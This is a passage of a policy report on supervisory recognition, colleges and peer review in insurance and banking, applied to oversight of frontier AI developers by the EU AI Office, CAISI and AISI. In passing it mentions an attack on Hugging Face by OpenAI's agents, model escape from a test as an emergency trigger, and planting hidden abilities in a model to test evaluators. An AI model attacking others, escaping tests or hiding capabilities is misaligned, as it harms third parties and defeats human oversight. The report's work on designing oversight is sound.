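### What a host notices after recognition

The gaps in the rating rules were easy to find because anyone could read the statutes. It is much harder to detect when a supervisor has the right laws but has stopped enforcing them. The EU's latest review of foreign banking regimes shows how little a host may learn about enforcement.

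The European Banking Authority (EBA), which advises the Commission on equivalence in banking, sent questionnaires to all 26 jurisdictions whose banking rules the EU recognises, including China, India, Switzerland and the United States. EBA (2025) describes the exercise as mainly a review of the foreign authorities' self-assessments, supplemented with public sources and the EBA's own data. The EBA made no visits and did not independently verify the supervision, so it could not examine how the authorities enforced their rules in practice. It sent its findings to the EU institutions in a confidential report.

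This was the first review to cover every recognised jurisdiction, coming eleven years after the EU recognised the first 17. The EBA had reviewed a smaller group in 2021. Questionnaires have some value, since an authority that must report every important change to its rules cannot easily repeal a rule unnoticed. But they are unlikely to reveal that an authority has become reluctant to punish its largest bank. The Bermuda assessors had at least read some of the supervisor's reports on individual insurers before recognition.

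The AI Office would have the same difficulty if it relied on questionnaires. CAISI could accurately report that it still tested every covered model, even if it had cut its testers' time from six weeks to one.

### When the threat works

Four quantities determine whether a home state has reason to fear withdrawal: the chance that the host detects lax supervision, the chance that it then acts, the loss to the home state if it does, and what the home state saves by being lax. The threat deters only if

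chance of detection × chance of action × loss to the home state > saving from laxity.

Suppose a home state saves €30 million a year by supervising its insurers less strictly, and would lose €400 million if the host ended recognition. If the host has a 50% chance of noticing, and a 50% chance of ending recognition once it has noticed, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × €400 million, or €100 million. The home state can therefore expect to lose more than it saves. In the table, one or two of these invented figures change at a time.

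| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of action | Loss to home state | Expected loss | Exceeds the €30 million saving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular inspections, willing host | 50% | 50% | €400 million | €100 million | Yes |
| Questionnaires only | 10% | 50% | €400 million | €20 million | No |
| Regular inspections, dependent host | 50% | 5% | €400 million | €10 million | No |
| Regular inspections, smaller sanction | 50% | 80% | €100 million | €40 million | Yes |

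The host will withdraw recognition only if the harm it avoids is greater than the cost of losing access. Suppose lax supervision exposes the host to €50 million of expected harm, but ending recognition would cost it €200 million because its insurers would have to pay more for cover. Withdrawal would leave the host worse off, and a home state that understands this can ignore the threat. If the host instead stopped relying on the home supervisor for one type of insurance, it might avoid €30 million of harm at a cost of €10 million. This smaller sanction would be a stronger deterrent, even though it would hurt the home state less, because the host might actually use it.

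The same calculation applies to the Swiss problem, in which recognition ends over an unrelated dispute. If the chance of that is 50%, strict supervision protects the home state in only half of cases, and the expected loss from laxity in the table's first row falls from €100 million to €50 million.

The EU is a dependent host in clearing. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and pays if one of them defaults. European banks rely heavily on London's clearing houses. The EU has wanted to move more of that business to its own territory since Brexit, but it has extended its recognition of the British rules each time the deadline approached. In January 2025 it added three years, to the end of June 2028, and the responsible commissioner explained that "we are avoiding short-term risks", according to Agence Europe's *Central counterparties, equivalence of UK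 and EU rules extended*. The end date alone did not make the threat of withdrawal credible. British supervision of clearing may well be excellent, but fear of losing EU recognition is probably not the main reason.

The calculation leaves out other reasons to be strict. A home state also has its own policyholders and reputation to protect. Laxity often results from staff shortages rather than choice. A threat from abroad matters most where the home state's interests differ from the host's.

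### Frontier AI and the dependent host

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all frontier models. If the EU lost access to American models, European companies and hospitals would have to replace them with Chinese or weaker ones. This dependence resembles the EU's reliance on London clearing houses, but on a larger scale, so perhaps no host could credibly threaten to withdraw recognition from the United States.

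Withdrawing recognition would not shut American developers out of the European market, since they already sell there without it. If the AI Office recognised American testing and later changed its mind, European customers would keep their models, and the Office would go back to running its own tests. The threat would be credible because withdrawal would cost the EU fairly little, but it would also be weak. If recognition saved each of five American developers €20 million a year in repeated tests and paperwork, ending it would cost them €100 million a year between them. With a 50% chance that the EU detected lax oversight and a 50% chance that it then acted, the expected loss would be €25 million a year. An American government that believed lighter oversight kept its companies ahead of China would not tighten it to avoid that loss.

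The EU can impose a much stronger sanction by ordering a model off the market, but doing this to several leading American models would immediately hurt Europeans. The Commission might do it after a serious incident, but is very unlikely to do it just because CAISI had cut its testing time. Fines are more useful because customers can keep using the model. However, the AI Office can fine only the developer, and only for breaching its own duties. The developer may not have breached any, even if its home supervisor has become careless.

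The threat should work better against smaller home states. If Canada were the home supervisor of one successful developer, the EU could manage without that company's models, while the Canadian government would care a great deal about its largest AI firm's European sales. Recognition would then give the EU some influence over Canadian supervision. But most of the risk comes from models made outside these smaller states.

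A host can also weaken its threat to withdraw by relying too heavily on recognition. If the AI Office moved its evaluators to other work, it would need months to rebuild a testing team, and withdrawing before then would leave it with no test results. To keep the threat credible, it would have to keep some people testing dangerous capabilities even while it trusted the Americans, which reduces the saving that made recognition attractive.

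### The export controls of June 2026

The home state can also cut off the supply of models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had to withdraw them, and they did not return until 1 July, as Conner recounts. Foreign customers lost access for 19 days without any decision by their own governments.

In June the American government itself interrupted its companies' sales abroad. This was not a dispute about recognition, and nothing suggests that the United States meant to punish a foreign regulator. But a European official who planned to threaten an American supervisor with withdrawal would have to take it into account. The EU would normally assume that the United States wants its companies to sell abroad, but the American government may fear lost sales less than that, at least for a few weeks and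 where it sees its own security at stake.

Switzerland's response to the EU also shows that a host that withdraws recognition may face retaliation, even from a much smaller country. If the EU ended recognition of American oversight, it would have to pay for more evaluators, and it could also lose access to American models if the United States restricted exports in response. Suppose resuming its own tests would cost the EU €10 million, and there is a 5 percent chance that the United States would cut off models worth €2 billion to European users. The expected cost of withdrawal would then be €110 million. Officials who would have withdrawn recognition at a cost of €10 million might hesitate at that figure.

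This argument has a limit. The controls also hurt an American company, and the government lifted them within three weeks. If an administration used them against Europe over every regulatory quarrel, it would push European customers towards other suppliers. The risk of retaliation makes the threat of a complete break less credible, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid a small, predictable sanction.

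### Smaller sanctions

A host that recognised an AI regime separately for each purpose could suspend only the part it no longer trusted. If CAISI's biological tests became careless, for example, the AI Office could resume its own biological tests and still accept American results on cyberattacks. It could also impose extra tests on one developer, or shorten the period of recognition from two years to six months. These measures apply insurance and financial practice to AI, and no government has proposed them in this form.

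Extra local testing also improves detection. Suppose the Office retested one in four American-tested models, chosen at random, and a retest exposed a careless American test four times in five. The Office would then have a 20 percent chance of catching a given careless test. If CAISI tested four models carelessly, the chance of catching at least one would be about 59 percent. The Office would need far fewer staff than if it tested every model, and it would learn more than the EBA could from its questionnaires.

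The Office could then increase the sanction as the evidence grows. After one serious discrepancy, it might retest half the models instead of a quarter. After a second, it might stop accepting American results for that risk until CAISI had corrected its methods. Each step would place little burden on Europe and would be hard to portray as an attack on American industry. It would also inconvenience developers, who might press CAISI to improve its work. They might equally ask Washington to complain about the Office, which is one reason to publish the steps before any dispute begins.

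The threat of withdrawal does not work if the Office cannot obtain the model to retest it. When AISI lost early access to American models in September, the UK had no agreed response. A recognition decision could provide one by making access a condition, so that the host automatically stopped relying on American results for any model it was not allowed to retest. The host would not have to prove that anyone had been lax, because a refusal of access is immediately obvious. But it would still have to decide whether to let people use the model without a test of its own.

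## Can supervisors check one another through colleges and peer review?

The threat of withdrawal has no effect if the host never learns that the home supervisor has become careless. Insurance supervisors have two ways to learn more than they would from a questionnaire. They can join a supervisory college, a standing group in which the supervisors of one cross-border firm watch it together. They can also use peer review, in which officials from other authorities examine a supervisor's work.

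Colleges and peer review cover different things, though people often treat them as one safeguard. The college of a French insurance group could discuss the group's capital every year without anyone asking whether the French supervisor has enough inspectors. Peer reviewers could find a shortage of inspectors without learning anything about that group.

### How a college works

Suppose a French group owns insurers in Spain and Poland and has a large branch in Austria. The supervisors first agree on a leader, called the group supervisor. Under the international standard, IAIS's *ICP 25 Supervisory Cooperation and Coordination*, they start with the home supervisor of the group's head company, here the French one. If several authorities could do the job, they consider where the board meets, where the group does most of its business, and which authority has the best skills, resources and powers.

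Article 248 of Solvency II, reproduced in EIOPA's *Rights and duties of the group supervisor and the other supervisors*, gives the French, Spanish and Polish supervisors and EIOPA seats in the college. The Austrian supervisor may also take part, but only to exchange information. Some group supervisors set up a smaller core college for the most important members and keep the others informed of its discussions.

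Members of a college need to know that the others will keep their information confidential. The IAIS vets the secrecy laws of every supervisor that signs its multilateral memorandum on exchanging information, and a college can rely on that vetting, according to its *Application Paper on Supervisory Colleges* (2021). As a basic rule, officials may not pass on confidential information they receive, even after they leave their jobs. If the French group bought an insurer in a country whose supervisor had not signed, the other members would assess that country's laws themselves. A supervisor that failed the assessment could still send information to the college, but by default it would receive only public information.

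The group supervisor then puts the working rules into a written agreement. In the EU, EIOPA's *Coordination arrangements* requires the agreement to specify the minimum information that members exchange, how often they exchange it and in what language. The members must also agree on a work plan for the next 12 months and an emergency plan. In a typical year they exchange figures, meet at least once and perhaps inspect part of the group together. The group's senior managers may attend part of the meeting to answer questions.

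A college is useful because each supervisor sees only part of the group. Suppose the Spanish insurer has lent €200 million to its French parent, and the Polish insurer has lent it €150 million. Each loan may look safe to the local supervisor, but a supervisor who knows about both can see that the parent depends on its subsidiaries for €350 million. Article 249 of Solvency II therefore requires supervisors to send one another relevant information without delay, as EIOPA's *Cooperation and exchange of information between supervisory authorities* sets out. From January 2027, new guidelines will also cover how colleges share a group's own assessment of its risks, according to EIOPA's *Final report on revised GLs on info exchange* (2026).

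A college cannot overrule a member by majority vote. Each supervisor makes the decisions about the company it supervises, and the written agreement is not legally binding. If the Polish supervisor thinks the French one is too lenient, the IAIS rules offer little beyond further discussion. In the EU, by contrast, a supervisor that has asked for information and waited two weeks without result can refer the matter to EIOPA, which has legal powers to settle disputes. If members cannot agree on the college's working rules, the group supervisor must follow EIOPA's decision.

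If the Spanish insurer's capital falls below the legal minimum, any supervisor that finds out must immediately call a meeting of the others. Under the emergency plan, they tell one another which companies are in trouble, how bad their finances are and what each authority has done about it. The largest international groups also have a crisis management group, which should include, where possible, the authorities that would wind up a failed insurer. Supervisors must therefore talk to one another, but the rules do not settle who gets the remaining assets, so the Spanish supervisor may still try to keep the Spanish insurer's money in Spain.

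### The college that AIG already had

AIG had a supervisory college before its near-collapse in 2008. Scott Polakoff, acting director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, the group's American home supervisor, told Congress in March 2009 that the agency had held annual meetings with AIG's foreign supervisors and American state insurance regulators. The company gave presentations at these meetings, and the supervisors could question its managers.

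The agency mainly supervised savings banks, and it was responsible for AIG because the group owned a small one. AIG's derivatives subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, on a huge volume of debt, including mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, concluded in 2011 that the agency lacked the ability to supervise a group of AIG's size and complexity. The agency had not recognised the danger of the swaps or understood that it was responsible for the whole group, including the subsidiary that sold them.

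Other supervisors in the group also missed serious risks. State regulators supervised AIG's American life insurers, which lost billions of dollars because the group lent out their securities and invested the cash it received in mortgage bonds.

Members of a college learn about the whole group mainly from the college's leader and the company. If neither understands a risk, the other members are likely to be told there is no problem. The case shows this weakness, which more frequent meetings would not have fixed.

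Even so, AIG is not a fair test of today's colleges. In November 2008, two months after the rescue, the G20's leaders called for colleges for all major cross-border financial firms, including insurers, according to CLMR's *IAIS Adopts a Supervisory Paper on Supervisory Colleges*. Under the current IAIS standard, the group supervisor and the other members must all look for gaps in supervision, and a college may include the supervisors of important non-insurance companies, such as the AIG subsidiary. But the standard cannot make a weak group supervisor competent, so someone has to examine that supervisor as well.

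Outsiders had done little to check financial supervisors in the United States before 2008. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been assessing countries' financial supervision since 1999, but completed its first full assessment of the United States only in 2010. In an earlier assessment, the IMF might have questioned why a savings bank agency supervised one of the world's largest insurance groups.

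### What EIOPA has found

EIOPA now attends many colleges itself. In 2025 it took part in 33 of the 60 European colleges, choosing them by risk (EIOPA, 2026). It also attended seven colleges for insurance groups from outside the EU and seven for financial conglomerates led by banks. It visited national supervisors ten times, joined nine platforms on which supervisors cooperate, and took part in three joint on-site inspections. In 2024 it made 12 visits and attended 41 colleges (EIOPA, 2025).

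These figures measure activity and cannot show how often a college found a problem that the lead supervisor had missed, which a host considering recognition would most want to know. Three joint inspections also seems few, though national supervisors may have carried out others without EIOPA.

The evidence on peer review is better. EIOPA's *Peer Review on Product Oversight and Governance (POG)* (2023) examined how 30 national authorities supervise the design of insurance products, especially life insurance that doubles as an investment. These products can be hard for customers to understand, and a bad one can cost a household much of its savings. Each authority completed a questionnaire about its own work, and the reviewers followed up with fieldwork. They looked at staffing, risk assessment, guidance to insurers, internal procedures and inspections.

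Only six of the 30 authorities broadly met expectations: those of Belgium, France, Ireland, Italy, Malta and the Netherlands. Eighteen met few of them, including the German, Spanish and Luxembourg authorities. EIOPA made 110 recommendations and publicly named the authorities each one concerned. For example, it told 24 of the 30 to improve their internal procedures.

All these authorities applied the same EU rules. A foreign government that compared only the rules would have found almost no difference between Ireland and Germany, yet EIOPA put their supervisors in its top and bottom groups. This is strong evidence that a host should examine how an authority works before relying on it. The review also suggests that peer reviewers can be tough. National supervisors helped carry it out and had reason to go easy on one another, but more than half of them were placed in the lowest group.

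Getting authorities to improve is harder. EIOPA returns after each review to see which recommendations they have carried out.

| Subject and year of the review | Authorities that received recommendations | Recommendations | Result at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on insurers' directors and major shareholders, 2019 | 28 | 78 | 47 fully carried out |
| Cooperation between home and host supervisors, 2020 | 24 | 50 | 33 fully and 5 partly carried out |
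| Product oversight, 2023 | 30 | 110 | Progress, but uneven |

The figures for 2019 come from EIOPA's *Follow up Report to the Peer Review on the propriety assessment* (2022). Agence Europe's *EIOPA calls for improved supervision of propriety assessment* (2022) reported that five authorities had carried out less than half of their recommendations, and that one of those had done nothing. The figures for 2020 come from GRC Report's *EIOPA Reports Progress on Insurance Supervisory Collaboration Across EU*. Across these two reviews, authorities fully carried out 80 of 128 recommendations, or 62.5 percent.

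The 2020 review is the most relevant to recognition because it examined whether home and host supervisors keep each other informed when an insurer sells across borders. EIOPA found that their practices differed and recommended better exchange of information about newly authorised insurers and insurers' plans to operate in other countries (Financial Institutions News, 2020). Even in the EU, which has shared law and a central authority, supervisors did not reliably tell one another basic facts about insurers.

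The product review also took a long time. It covered supervision up to March 2022, EIOPA published it in July 2023, and the follow-up appeared in June 2026. EIOPA (2026) reports that by then supervisors had, in several cases, made insurers change or withdraw products or reduce costs. Progress was weakest where authorities had to change their methods, organisation or resources. A supervisor can publish new guidance quickly, but hiring and training people to enforce it takes longer.

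In 2012 the IAIS also carried out a self-assessment and peer review of how its members cooperate and exchange information, and it used the results in its 2014 guidance on colleges. However, neither the IAIS nor the IMF can give orders to a national supervisor, and governments can ignore findings they dislike.

### A college for one AI developer

A college is only as useful as the supervision its members carry out, and no federal authority in the United States supervises frontier developers the way insurance supervisors watch insurers. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Wills for the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes what such supervision would involve. Public officials would read a developer's internal documents, observe its meetings and interview staff at all levels, and they would have discretion to act on what they learned.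 At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

The system would rest on a law that prohibited certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Wills prefers supervision to detailed rules because AI changes quickly and officials can adjust their approach as they learn. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would achieve the aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

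Continuous access is especially important for models that the public has not seen. Wills points out that supervisors could learn of new capabilities before a developer announced them and monitor how the developer used its own AI tools.

Wills argues for national supervision and does not propose an international college. The design below applies the insurance rules to OpenAI, and no government appears to have proposed it. An American authority would lead the college. The other members would be the AI Office, AISI and the authorities of a few other countries with many users. Because some of the information would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the college would need a small core group as well as a full membership.

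| Information | What members would use it for | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training and planned release dates | Testing at the same time instead of one after another | All members |
| Test results, with the version, safeguards and tools used | Comparison with their own results | All members, without dangerous details |
| Models that only the company's staff use | Preparing for theft or loss of control | Core members |
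| Security of model weights, including attempted thefts | Judging whether the developer can protect its models | Core members, at the developer's offices |
| Serious incidents | Warning users and looking for similar faults | All members, at once |

The home authority would do most of the daily supervision. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups. Teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people, two to three times the AI Office's whole evaluation unit in July. With a college, only the home authority would need a full team for each developer, and each host could send one or two specialists. This is the best practical argument for a college, since most hosts could never watch five companies continuously on their own.

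The members would also need to agree in advance when to call an emergency meeting. Insurance supervisors can use a capital figure as the trigger, while an AI college could list events, such as the theft of a model's weights, a model's escape from a test, or a test result above an agreed danger level. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have qualified. Under a rule like the one in Solvency II, the first authority to learn of it would have had to call a meeting immediately.

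It is less clear who could lead the college. For the largest insurance groups, the IAIS tells supervisors to consider which authority would have direct powers over the head company. CAISI has no such powers over OpenAI, and the AI Office cannot inspect the company's San Francisco offices. Like the AIG college, a college led by CAISI would therefore have a leader without the means to supervise the whole company. But CAISI understands frontier models far better than the savings bank agency understood credit default swaps, so what it lacks is mostly legal power. Congress could grant it that power by passing a law of the kind Wills describes.

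### What the 2026 partnerships provide

The existing agreements between AI institutes are much more modest. On 25 May 2026, Narayan signed a memorandum in Canberra between AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute. The institutes are to share information on what frontier models can do, exchange research findings and work on good testing practice, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. They may also exchange staff. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) notes that Australia was still setting up its institute. AISI therefore probably had more to offer than to gain at first.

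The UK and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October, two days after news that AISI had regained early access to American models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes regular exchanges on capabilities, new risks and testing methods, and says the two sides will explore coordinated evaluations. It also provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. The governments plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, but neither has agreed to accept the other's findings about a developer.

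Australia and Canada have a similar agreement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) gives them 180 days to write a work plan. They settle disputes by consultation, and either can leave with six months' notice. The memorandum creates no legally binding duties and does not authorise them to share classified information.

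Insurance colleges also rest on agreements without legal force, but their members have powers that AISI lacks. The Spanish supervisor can make the Spanish insurer hand over its accounts and then share them with the college, whereas AISI cannot make OpenAI hand over anything. None of these partnerships concerns a particular company or includes the home authority of OpenAI or Anthropic. They connect host countries that all want to know more about the same American developers.

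### Trade secrets and classified findings

Insurance colleges address the problem of trade secrets fairly well by checking each member's secrecy laws. AI institutes would need stricter rules than they have now. The agreement between Australia and Canada only requires each government to try to give the other reasonable notice before disclosing confidential material to a third party. Few developers would hand over details of an unreleased model on those terms.

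Secrecy laws are not enough to protect the models themselves. Wills warns that access to company information could make supervisors a target for hackers. Members could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's own systems and keep only their conclusions. This would be much like the joint inspections that insurance supervisors carry out at a company.

The insurance model offers almost no help with classified findings. The IAIS lets each supervisor decide what to share, so the US government could lawfully tell the college nothing about a dangerous capability that CAISI had found. If British, Canadian and Australian officials heard about it through the Five Eyes, some members of the college would know about a danger they could not mention to the AI Office.

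CAISI could give the AI Office only its conclusion, for example that a model needs stronger safeguards before release. In an emergency, the Office could act on that warning without knowing the details. A report that a model was safe would be much less useful, because the Office could not see how CAISI had reached that view. The Office would again have to trust the home authority, which the college was meant to make less necessary.

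### Unequal expertise and a dominant home authority

Insurance supervisors also differ considerably in skill. Colleges handle this by giving the most important work to a core group, and EIOPA gives technical help to weaker national authorities. AISI could similarly lend staff to other AI institutes, an option its partnerships with Canada and Australia allow it to explore. This would raise standards gradually, though an institute that had learned everything from AISI would tend to share its blind spots.

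Peer review is harder to transfer because it needs enough qualified reviewers. EIOPA can draw on 30 national authorities, while only a few governments have people who could judge CAISI's work on biological weapons. If AISI and CAISI reviewed each other in alternate years, each would have a strong reason to soften its criticism. AISI would have a further reason because it depends on American goodwill for access to unreleased models.

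Reviewers could partly avoid this problem by using a test with a known answer. Laboratory accreditors already do something similar when they have laboratories measure identical samples and check which ones get the wrong result. For AI, an independent team could train a small model to hide a particular ability and ask each institute to find it. An institute that missed the ability could not easily blame the result on its reviewers' opinions. But finding a planted fault would not show that an institute has the time, access or political freedom to look for real ones.

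The review would also need to be much faster than EIOPA's, whose follow-up on product oversight came four years after the end of the period it had examined. On that timetable, reviewers who examined AI testing up to late 2026 would check for improvements in late 2030. A useful AI review would have to finish within a few months and focus on one question, such as how testers get access to unreleased models.

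The home authority's dominance is the most serious obstacle. Inside the EU, a small country can take its complaint about a large one to EIOPA. No organisation has similar authority over both Washington and Brussels. EIOPA also sits in seven colleges for groups from outside the EU, which is a closer precedent, but it can use its powers there only on the European members. If the foreign supervisor leading a college refuses to share its analysis of the parent company, the European supervisors can press the local insurer for information and restrict its activities in Europe.

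The AI Office could respond in the same way by using its powers over models sold in Europe. A college would give it earlier notice of problems and help it ask better questions, but would offer little protection against a home government that decides to stop cooperating, as the White House briefly did with AISI in September.

A college might still help prevent a dominant home authority from becoming too deferential to the companies it oversees. Wills warns that this can happen to supervisors, especially when the companies pay much higher salaries. Bank supervisors try to prevent it by rotating staff and making them wait before they take jobs with a company they supervised. Foreign members of a college could also help, because their governments gain less from an American developer's success than the American government does. But they would need to meet the company's staff and see its documents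 themselves, rather than rely on a summary from the college's leader.

The host authorities could start a college without the United States. The AI Office, AISI and the Canadian and Australian institutes all hold, or will hold, some information about the same developers, so a college could notice if OpenAI described an incident differently in Brussels and London. Members would first need secrecy agreements with one another, and AISI would need to check what its voluntary agreements with developers allow it to share. The college could not see inside the companies as an American supervisor could, but it could begin under existing law and would give the hosts some shared evidence for judging the home authority's work.

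## Does recognition lower standards?

A supervisory college can help a host discover that a home supervisor has become lax, but recognition may also give the home country a reason to weaken its oversight. At present, a developer that sells in the EU must follow the AI Act wherever it has its head office, so it cannot avoid the Act by moving to a country with weaker rules. If the EU accepted the oversight of several other countries, the developer could move to the one where compliance costs least and keep its European customers. Governments that wanted its jobs and taxes might relax their rules to attract it, and others might follow, in a race to the bottom.

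### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B both want to attract firms that sell in a third country, the host, which recognises both regimes. The firms bring €100 million a year in wages and taxes. The firms split evenly between A and B if the rules are equally strict, and otherwise all choose the laxer country. A country with lax rules also loses €20 million a year, because some firms fail and harm its own residents. The table gives each country's yearly gain in millions of euros, with A's first.

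| | B stays strict | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A relaxes | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

If B stays strict, A gains €80 million by relaxing and only €50 million by staying strict. If B relaxes, A gains €30 million by relaxing too and nothing by staying strict. Whatever B does, A does better by relaxing, and the same is true of B. Both end up with €30 million, although each would have had €50 million if both had stayed strict. The table omits the host's losses because neither A nor B has to pay them.

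The result changes if a lax country risks losing recognition. Suppose that risk has an expected cost of €40 million a year.

| | B stays strict | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A relaxes | 40, 0 | −10, −10 |

Now each country does better by staying strict, whatever the other does. With these invented figures, any expected cost above €30 million is enough.

If the host recognises only regimes that meet a minimum standard, A and B can still compete, but only down to that minimum. This does little harm if the minimum is close to what the host itself would demand, but if it is much lower, both countries have a reason to settle there. The minimum has to cover enforcement as well as the law.

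The example assumes that firms care only about cost, but a strict supervisor can also help a firm win customers. *Regulatory rigour helps to attract life reinsurers* (Kent, 2026) quotes the chief executive Suzanne Williams, who believes that Bermuda's combination of rigorous regulation and a good business environment attracts life reinsurers. People who do business in Bermuda have an obvious interest in saying so, but the view is plausible because an insurer has to trust its reinsurer for decades.

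### Shadow insurance

The best-measured case of insurance business moving to lighter rules happened mostly without any recognition decision. From 2000, new American rules required life insurers to hold much larger reserves against some new policies. In 2002 South Carolina began to let insurers set up captives that could take over those policies under lighter rules, and other states followed. If the ordinary rules required $150 million against policies that would probably cost $100 million, and the captive's rules required $110 million, the insurance group could free $40 million by signing a contract between two of its own companies.

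In *Shadow Insurance* (2013, revised 2016), Koijen and Yogo measured how much liability American life insurers passed to "shadow" reinsurers from 2002 to 2012. They used the insurers' annual filings, which must list reinsurance agreements. They defined a shadow reinsurer as one that belonged to the same group as the insurer, had no rating from the agency A.M. Best and was not authorised in the insurer's home state. The liabilities passed to these companies grew from $11 billion to $364 billion in ten years. In 2012 only 78 of 521 insurers used shadow reinsurers, but those 78 had 48 percent of the market. They passed on 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from 2 cents in 2002.

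Some of these reinsurers were in American states, and others were offshore. The share of all reinsurance within insurance groups that went to Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands rose from 9 percent in 2002 to 46 percent in 2012. MetLife's largest insurance company passed on $39.1 billion, nearly three times its capital, and a MetLife captive in Barbados took on $28.4 billion.

Shadow insurance lowered prices for customers. Koijen and Yogo estimated how buyers choose between life insurers, then calculated what would happen if shadow insurance disappeared. For the average company that used it, costs would rise by 13.3 percent and prices by 10.4 percent. The industry would sell $6.8 billion less life insurance a year, or about 7 percent of the market.

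The estimate of the added risk is less certain, because most captives keep their accounts secret. Koijen and Yogo assumed that captives had no capital of their own by the standards for ordinary insurers, and that the policies transferred to captives were as risky as those the insurers kept. On these assumptions, the average insurer using captives was 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years as it appeared, and the industry's expected loss was $14.4 billion, about a quarter of what the state guarantee funds could pay. Accounts that Iowa published for eight captives give the assumption about capital some support, since six of them had significantly negative capital by ordinary standards. Koijen and Yogo say they cannot tell whether shadow insurance increased losses or only offset reserve rules that were too strict.

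The incentives were close to those in the two-country example. States competed for captives because captives brought jobs and taxes. When a captive failed, its liabilities went back to the insurer that had sold the policies, and then to guarantee funds in the states where the customers lived, so the captive's own state did not directly bear the loss. By 2013, 26 states had some version of the captive laws. Vermont required some captives to have only $250,000 of capital and let them count a bank's letter of credit as an asset.

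But the insurers' home states let them count this reinsurance even though no state had examined the captives' supervision and found it equivalent. An equivalence assessment would at least have forced someone to ask how much capital the captives had. The NAIC later adopted a guideline that makes insurers back part of such reinsurance with high-quality assets.

### Life reinsurance in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands

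A larger movement is now under way in asset-intensive reinsurance, in which a life insurer passes on annuities or savings policies together with the investment risk on the assets behind them. *BILTIR signals continued scrutiny of Bermuda life reinsurance asset strategies* (Bolivar, 2026) puts Bermuda's life reinsurance market at $1.52 trillion. The Royal Gazette, citing Wall Street Journal figures, reports that American insurers have passed more than $1.1 trillion offshore, including $75 billion to the Cayman Islands.

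In IAIS's *Issues Paper on structural shifts in the life insurance sector* (2025), insurance supervisors concluded that such deals appear to grow partly because companies take advantage of differences between countries' rules on reserves, capital and investment. They also listed low taxes, easier access to investors' money, specialist investment skills and supervisory recognition among the causes. Bermuda has adopted a 15 percent minimum tax on large groups, which should weaken the tax motive there.

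The IAIS also asked nine insurers and reinsurers in several countries to value the same simplified American annuities under their local rules. The assets they would have to hold ranged from $53 million to $68 million, so the highest figure was 28 percent above the lowest. The gap does not measure how lax any country is, because the companies chose their own investments and their results differed even within a single country. The IAIS warns against using the figures to rank regimes.

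In the riskiest type of asset-intensive reinsurance, the insurer transfers its assets to the reinsurer and keeps no collateral. The IAIS finds that in the United States this type is more common with highly rated reinsurers from recognised countries. Recognition may therefore have removed a requirement for collateral that used to be in the host's own rules. Most insurers still ask for collateral, since about 85 percent of Bermuda's asset-intensive deals are fully collateralised.

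Bermuda has meanwhile become stricter. Its supervisor must now approve every transfer of an existing block of life policies in advance, and can refuse if the insurer's own supervisor has concerns. Reinsurers must also have enough liquid assets to cover 105 percent of their needs after a severe shock. Nobody had publicly threatened to withdraw Bermuda's recognition, though foreign supervisors were watching its life reinsurers closely.

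Bermuda is still the largest offshore centre for life reinsurance, but it lost market share in 2025 while the Cayman Islands gained, according to AM Best figures in *Cayman gains ground on Bermuda in offshore life reinsurance* (Shefchik, 2026). The gain came from new American "sidecars", companies that let outside investors put money behind an insurer's policies. The Cayman Islands have no equivalence decision from the EU, and the IAIS does not list them among the countries American regulators recognise as reciprocal. An offshore centre can therefore attract business without recognition, though the figures do not show whether Bermuda's stricter rules caused the shift.

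American regulators are responding. *US regulators seek tighter rules for offshore life reinsurance* (Kent, 2026) reported that in August they were working on tighter capital standards for life business that insurers pass to the Cayman Islands. In late September, delegates at a Bermuda conference attended by the NAIC's president, Scott White, heard that some offshore deals might face tougher requirements. The Cayman industry has asked the regulators to reconsider, according to *Cayman reinsurers challenge NAIC over proposed capital rules* (Kent, 2026). The United States, as host, is therefore closing the gap through rules for its own insurers, which it could do whether or not it recognised the other regime.

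### Insurers that failed under a distant home supervisor

The EU's internal market relies on recognition much more heavily than Solvency II's equivalence decisions do. An insurer licensed in one member state can sell in all the others, and its home authority supervises its finances. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also take part. Host authorities cannot refuse a company because they doubt its supervisor.

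The failures of three insurers that sold across borders show the danger of recognition. Gable Insurance was licensed in Liechtenstein but sold mainly in other countries, including the UK, and went bankrupt in November 2016. Alpha Insurance, a Danish company whose customers included British taxi drivers, went bankrupt in May 2018. CBL Insurance Europe, an Irish company, mainly insured building work in France. The Irish central bank stopped it from taking new business in February 2018, and a court ordered its liquidation two years later.

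Much of the cost fell outside the home country. The British compensation scheme, funded by levies on other UK financial firms, paid eligible customers of Gable and Alpha, usually 90 percent of a claim, or all of it for compulsory insurance. French customers of CBL Insurance Europe had to wait for whatever the liquidator could pay. Ireland's compensation fund covers only risks in Ireland, and France extended its guarantee fund to foreign insurers' building policies only for contracts made from July 2018, after the company had stopped selling. There seems to be no reliable total for the three failures, partly because French building cover lasts ten years and new claims can still arrive.

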